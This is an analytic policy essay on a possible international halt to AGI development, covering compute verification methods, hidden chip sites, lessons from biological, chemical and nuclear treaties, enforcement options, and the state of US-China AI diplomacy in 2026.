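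The best safeguards have to be in place before the act, because afterwards nobody would be left who could enforce them. Davidson and colleagues recommend giving several parties access to the most capable systems, checking for secret loyalties and training AI to refuse to help with a coup. Several institutions could also have to approve each use of the AI, under an authorisation that expires on a fixed date. But a company that invited outside institutions to share control would have to tell them what it was planning, and some of them would try to stop it.

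### People bound by other people's agreements

A multilateral act avoids giving one company or government this power, but it still coerces people who didn't agree to it. A country outside a treaty could lose access to chips or have its data centres attacked. Even members may have little influence. Under MIRI's draft treaty, for example, the US and China could amend the treaty without the other members' approval.

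Bostrom and colleagues discuss who should have a vote when an action would affect many people. Limiting the vote to those who could carry out the action is simple, but it can bias the result. Some of the others may be unable to act only because they thought the action was wrong and never prepared for it. In the case of AGI, the countries that raced to build it would decide for everyone, including any country that stayed out because it considered AGI too dangerous. Most of the people affected would also have no vote. Bostrom and colleagues do see a case for excluding a country that wants to vote but intends to go ahead whatever the result.

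The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty shows how unequal such an agreement can be. Under the treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, five countries kept their nuclear weapons and the others promised never to acquire any. In return, the others would get help with civilian nuclear power, and the five promised to negotiate disarmament in good faith. All five still have nuclear weapons. India refused to join, calling the treaty discriminatory.

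A halt on AGI could be fairer in one way, because the US and China would face the same limits on new models as every other country. But American companies own most of the world's AI chips, and both countries would keep their existing models. A poor country that has never trained a large model would give up the chance to build its own AI industry. It might also wait longer for medicines that better AI could have discovered, even though it did nothing to create the danger.

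These losses don't give any country a right to build an AGI that might kill everyone. The people of poorer countries would die too, and most of them have no more say over American and Chinese projects than they would over a treaty. But because of these losses, the countries that write the rules have a duty to share the benefits of the AI they keep and to let the others have a real vote on when the halt ends.

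One proposal would go further and give every participating country the means to monitor and halt dangerous AI projects anywhere in the world. This would protect smaller countries from the US and China, but it could bring back the unilateralist's curse. If twenty countries could each halt a project on their own, and each had a 10% chance of doing so by mistake, there would be an 88% chance that at least one did. Requiring any five to agree would cut this to about 4%, if their mistakes were independent. Five small countries could then stop an American or Chinese project without either government's permission.

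## Whether an international agreement could be verified, enforced and joined

A government that stops its own AGI projects under an agreement will want to know whether the other members have stopped theirs. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide verification into three tasks. Inspectors have to find the AI chips that already exist, track every new chip from the factory to a declared data centre, and check that nobody uses declared chips for banned work. They reviewed eight proposals and found that most of the effort goes into checking declared chips. They think the search for hidden chips is the most likely to fail, because hidden sites get harder to find as the number of chips needed for a dangerous AI falls.

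### How inspectors could check

#### Chip factories and sales records

New chips are the easiest to track. Besides TSMC, the industry depends on three makers of high-bandwidth memory (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) and on the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Inspectors at these companies could count AI chips and track them to their buyers. A factory for leading AI chips is currently too big and complex to build in secret. If tracking failed, governments could halt production. These measures need political permission more than new technology.

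Records are less useful for chips sold before the agreement. Using Epoch AI's data, Koopmanschap and Barten matched 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to the companies that owned them. They think further work could trace many of the others, but that would still leave about a million chips with no known owner. Inspectors would also still need to locate the chips whose owners are known.

#### Satellites and electricity use

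Governments can already search for data centres in satellite images without anyone's permission. The best sign is cooling equipment, because a data centre turns nearly all its electricity into heat. Satellite images reliably show sites that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. A program that Joshua Clymer wrote to spot data centres found every site above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits into a 12-metre container.

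Electricity records are less useful for finding hidden data centres. Unlike most businesses, a data centre draws almost the same power day and night, but so do smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. Inspectors would also need the local utility's help, and a government hiding a site could order the utility to refuse, or could build its own power station.

#### Inspectors on site

Inspectors inside a declared data centre can count the chips, install cameras and compare the building with its plans to rule out hidden rooms, as nuclear inspectors do. They can also check that chips under a shutdown order stay off.

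These methods are familiar, but companies and armies would worry about revealing their secrets. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) therefore recommend building AI data centres apart from other data centres and from sensitive military sites. Inspectors also can't find an undeclared site unless somebody tells them where to go.

#### Devices in and around the chips

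An inspector looking at a rack of chips can't tell whether they are training a banned model or forecasting the weather. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper based partly on 18 expert interviews, considers how hardware could report what the chips are being used for without revealing the model.

Chipmakers could build the reporting into the chip. Many chips already have some form of secure boot, which lets them start only with approved software. That software could sign a record of each training run, including its code and data. In principle this would give the most complete view of what the chips do, but the security might not withstand an attack by a government. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module with a high security certification. Engineers often can't repair such flaws after manufacture,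 and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

Inspectors could instead put separate devices around existing chips. Network taps would record samples of the data that chips send each other, and meters would record the chips' power use. Inspectors would rerun random parts of the declared training on computers that both sides trust, then check whether the declared work accounts for all the power used. If a cluster used enough power for 100 days of work but its operator declared only 80, the operator would have to account for the other 20.

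Verification is imprecise, so a developer could hide a small share of a cluster's work, or perhaps forge training records that pass the tests. Governments might also have to make and vet millions of devices. Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every problem they identified, but engineers have yet to build many of the tools or test them against determined attackers.

#### Whistleblowers, interviews and spies

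Human sources could report violations of every kind, and governments could start using them almost immediately. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4 and Google named 1,254 for Gemini, not counting everyone who built or maintained the data centres. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* also lists cooling technicians and hardware sellers as possible sources. An agreement could guarantee staff regular private meetings with inspectors and pay rewards for accurate reports.

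A government could defeat this by using a small, loyal group and watching it closely. The government will also need fewer people as AI takes over more of the work.

### A hidden site with 10,000 chips

Suppose a government bought 10,000 H100-equivalents before an agreement began and now wants to hide them. Running at half their theoretical speed, the chips would exceed the limit of 10²⁴ operations in MIRI's draft treaty in little more than a day. They would need about 19 months to match the computing power that Epoch AI estimates xAI used for Grok 4. If training methods became six times as efficient, the chips could produce a similar model in about three months.

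Sales records probably wouldn't reveal the site. It would hold one in every 2,000 AI chips sold by the end of 2025, and the million chips without a known owner could fill a hundred such sites.

If the government built an ordinary data centre, satellites would probably reveal it. The chips need only about 2,000 square metres, and just 3% of US commercial buildings under 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a row of towers beside a building that small would look odd. But the government could put the chips underground or in a factory that already has cooling towers. Monitoring devices wouldn't help, because nobody would have installed any.

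The remaining way to detect a secret site is through the people who know about it. If 200 people know and each has an independent 1% chance per year of telling an inspector or a foreign spy, there is an 87% chance that at least one does so within a year. If only 20 people know, the chance is 18%.

A site with 100,000 chips would be harder to hide but far more useful, since it could match Grok 4's training in about two months. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that a state could hide one underwater if it cared more about secrecy than cost. Satellites and supply records would probably reveal its construction. The finished site would be much harder to find, although maintenance might still be visible. A site in a mine would be easier to maintain.

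Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. They warn that little research has been done on deliberate hiding, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites than public studies suggest.

### What earlier treaties achieved

Treaties against biological, chemical and nuclear weapons have had very different results. Much of the difference comes from how easily other countries could detect the weapons and how much governments wanted them.

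More than 180 countries have joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped launch it and violated it from the start. The secret Soviet weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people, many of them at institutes that claimed to do ordinary medical research. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the government blamed bad meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after one of its directors, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989.

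This is a reason not to rely on whistleblowers. So many people shared the secret that, by the arithmetic above, it should have come out within a year, and it lasted longer. The arithmetic assumes that each person independently has a 1% chance of talking. The Soviet Union divided up the work, watched its scientists and rarely let them travel, so their chances were much lower than that and were not independent.

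The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, has 193 members and its own inspectors. By July 2023 they had confirmed that members had destroyed all their declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes. The inspectors had less success with small, undeclared stocks. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes, but investigators found that its forces later used chemical weapons again. Russia finished destroying its declared stock in 2017. The next year somebody used a Novichok nerve agent to poison Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy living in England. Britain blamed Russia, which denied it.

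A member of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand a challenge inspection at very short notice, and the inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote to stop it. This right is much stronger than the one in MIRI's draft, where a single council member can block an inspection. But no member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty has about 190 members, and nine countries have nuclear weapons today. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 might have them by the 1970s. The treaty is only part of the reason there are so few, since American protection also gave countries such as West Germany and Japan less reason to want a bomb.

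Some members also cheated. Inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared sites in the 1980s but missed its secret enrichment work in places they didn't inspect. An Iranian opposition group revealed the Natanz plant in 2002. Baker and colleagues point out that the International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies rather than through its own work.

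| Banned weapon | How visible it was | How much governments wanted it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | Hardly at all, since the work resembles medical research | Little in the US, which already had nuclear weapons, but a great deal in the Soviet Union | A huge secret programme for over 15 years |
| Chemical | Large stockpiles were visible, small batches weren't | Little among modern armies, more among a few governments | Members destroyed the declared stocks, but some attacks continued |
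| Nuclear | Reactors and large enrichment plants were visible, small buried plants much less so | Very much, in a few threatened countries | Few new nuclear powers, but several secret programmes |

AI would be at least as hard to control as nuclear weapons. Inspectors could detect large data centres about as easily as large nuclear plants, but research on better AI methods is as hard to detect as research on microbes. Control is also harder because almost every government and large company wants better AI. Chips are easier to control than microbes in one way, because a cheat can't easily replace hidden chips when they wear out, while anyone with a sample of microbes can grow more.

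Anyone secretly building a dangerous AI will also need to hide fewer chips as methods improve, whereas the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb stays about the same. Baker and colleagues therefore don't expect verification to work indefinitely. They would use it to monitor the most advanced AI, so that others have time to prepare defences before the same abilities spread.

### After somebody cheats

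Finding a violation doesn't stop it. In 2017, after a joint investigation blamed Syria's government for a sarin attack, Russia used its Security Council veto to end the investigators' mandate. An AI agreement could start with milder steps that are easier to agree on. Baker and colleagues suggest asking for an explanation, then investigating, and finally demanding more intrusive checks or a temporary shutdown of the suspect chips. But under MIRI's draft, the US and China could block such steps, so the steps would work best against smaller countries.

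Chipmakers could also build enforcement into the hardware. With a system called offline licensing, a chip slows down or stops unless its owner regularly enters a new code from the licensing authority. A hidden cluster would then become useless when its codes ran out, even if nobody found it. This wouldn't affect most chips already in use, and it would fail if owners could bypass the licensing check. It would also let whoever issued the codes shut down another country's AI industry without a military strike or cyberattack. Requiring several governments to approve any refusal to issue codes would make abuse harder, but each government might then be able to block a refusal to protect an ally.

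### Whether verification can replace trust

People who favour an agreement often argue that rivals don't need to trust each other if they can check each other's compliance. We can test this argument with the payoffs in *The Manhattan Trap*, where each state gets 3 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if only its rival races. Without verification, a state should hold back only if it is more than 50% confident that its rival will.

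Now suppose inspectors have an 80% chance of catching cheating early enough for the other state to start racing again, so that both end up with 1. Being cheated is then worth 0.8 on average instead of 0, and cheating an honest rival is worth 1.2 instead of 2. Each state needs to be only 10% confident that the other will comply.

Verification can matter even more when states want to win. If mutual restraint is worth only 1.5, no amount of trust is enough without verification, because each state does better by cheating an honest rival. With the same inspectors, each state needs to be only 40% confident that its rival will comply. The claim is mostly right, because verification replaces much of the trust states would otherwise need, but it replaces all of it only if detection is certain.

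Verification has to be fast as well as reliable. If inspectors took two years to find the 10,000-chip site, its owner might already have the model it wanted, while the other state's laboratories had stood idle. Verification also requires some trust in the equipment, because each government would worry that the other's network taps were spying on its models or could sabotage them. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides agree on simple, open designs, watch the devices being made and take random samples apart.

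### Where governments stand

The open letter *Pacing the Frontier* came out in July 2026, two months before Amodei's essay on the same theme. Neither the US nor China has agreed to slow AI development. They have talked mostly about how to handle accidents and misuse, which they can do without slowing down.

American and Chinese officials first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that they talked again in September 2026. After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington that month, the two governments announced further talks on AI's "risks and benefits" and a channel for reporting incidents. Their official statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, except that the American one uses Trump's preferred name for the technology, "super intelligence".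 After an accident like the Hugging Face break-in, one government could use the channel to tell the other quickly that nobody had ordered the attack.

In mid-November the channel still wasn't working, and senior officials were mostly contacting each other directly, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), which cites Reuters. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to set up the channel in Shenzhen and exchange good practice in testing advanced models. Shared tests could eventually help inspectors, but exchanging them doesn't commit anyone to stopping if a model fails.

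#### The Shenzhen meeting

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi asked for closer coordination on AI safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control, according to Xinhua's account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Chinese statement promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports no major breakthrough.

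HuffPost Greece's *Τραμπ*, which credits Reuters, reports that Trump told NBC he and Xi had agreed it was good to have at least minimal guardrails. When asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not discussed definitions. Without a definition, the agreement sets no limit that a government could break or an inspector could check.

Bessent also said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. This goes further than Xi's 2024 understanding with President Biden, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the new agreement appears in none of the written statements from the meeting, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. It would be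 very hard to verify, because foreign observers could hardly distinguish a general who approves whatever the AI recommends from one who considers each recommendation. It also restricts only how armies use AI, not how capable the AI can become.

#### What each government rejects

Trump has publicly opposed limits on AI development. Before the September summit he said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026), which quotes Bloomberg. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that he said afterwards that the US was "not going to be putting on brakes" and was ahead by at least a year. The measured lead is about seven months, and a president who believes it is longer will think he has more to lose from a limit. In Shenzhen he said the US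 opposed "any form of globalist regulation", though he added that "we have to watch it".

China's government talks about safety more readily, but it criticised Amodei's plan and hasn't offered to slow down either. Xi asks for human control of AI, which Chinese developers could claim to provide while continuing to build stronger models.

#### Who would join

An agreement to stop production of new chips could work with few members, because few countries make them. Finding old chips would require many more members, because a hidden site could be almost anywhere. Earlier treaties attracted members slowly. France and China joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty only in 1992, 24 years after it opened. The Chemical Weapons Convention gave countries a commercial reason to join by restricting trade in certain chemicals with non-members, much as MIRI proposes to do with chips.

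The US is already organising part of the chip supply chain, but without China. In November the US and nine partners, including Japan, South Korea and India, signed a declaration promising to cooperate against the theft and smuggling of AI technology. The partners don't include Taiwan, where TSMC is based, or the Netherlands, where ASML is. Officials who learn to track chips through this cooperation could later help verify a treaty. But China may not want to join a system that its rival built to keep chips away from it. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson responded to the declaration by saying that China opposes closed, exclusive groupings, according to VOA.

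The G20 leaders will meet in Miami on 14–15 December. The main topics are cutting red tape, energy security and new technologies, according to Mediafax's *Putin l-a refuzat pe Trump*. Trump and Xi agreed in September to meet there and could use the meeting to define the minimal guardrails, but a treaty is unlikely to start at a summit whose agenda favours less regulation.

### What might change governments' minds

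A frightening event could push governments to cooperate. Baker and colleagues point to the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, which led the US and the Soviet Union to cooperate unusually quickly. In June 1963 they agreed to set up a hotline, and that August they signed a partial ban on nuclear tests. The break-in at Hugging Face may have helped to produce an AI incident channel, but it killed nobody, and both governments still want to develop AI faster. A much worse accident might persuade them to cooperate, though it could also make each blame the other.

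Commercial interests could help as well. If inspectors could confirm how Chinese companies used American chips, Washington might sell more of them, which would give Beijing a reason to let the inspectors in. The offer may appeal less to Beijing than it used to. Bessent says China has ordered few of the H200 chips it is allowed to buy because it is trying to develop its own. Trump has suggested selling it the more advanced Blackwell chips in two or three years, when they are no longer the best, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*.

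American politics may also shift. The Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, and Democratic representative Yassamin Ansari wants to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. She was responding to an essay by Alexandr Wang, a co-author of the MAIM paper and now Meta's chief AI officer, who finds it hard to imagine people staying in control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than they are. But Ansari is only one representative, and a Congress that opposes Trump could also make it harder for him to keep promises to Xi.

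Governments could start by restricting only what they can already check. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year for secret underground nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. They couldn't agree, so the treaty banned tests in the air, in space and under water, which each side could detect from a distance, and allowed tests underground. A similar AI agreement would limit only training runs that need a data centre large enough for satellites to find. The nuclear powers kept testing underground for decades, and AI developers would probably shift to smaller runs and better methods.
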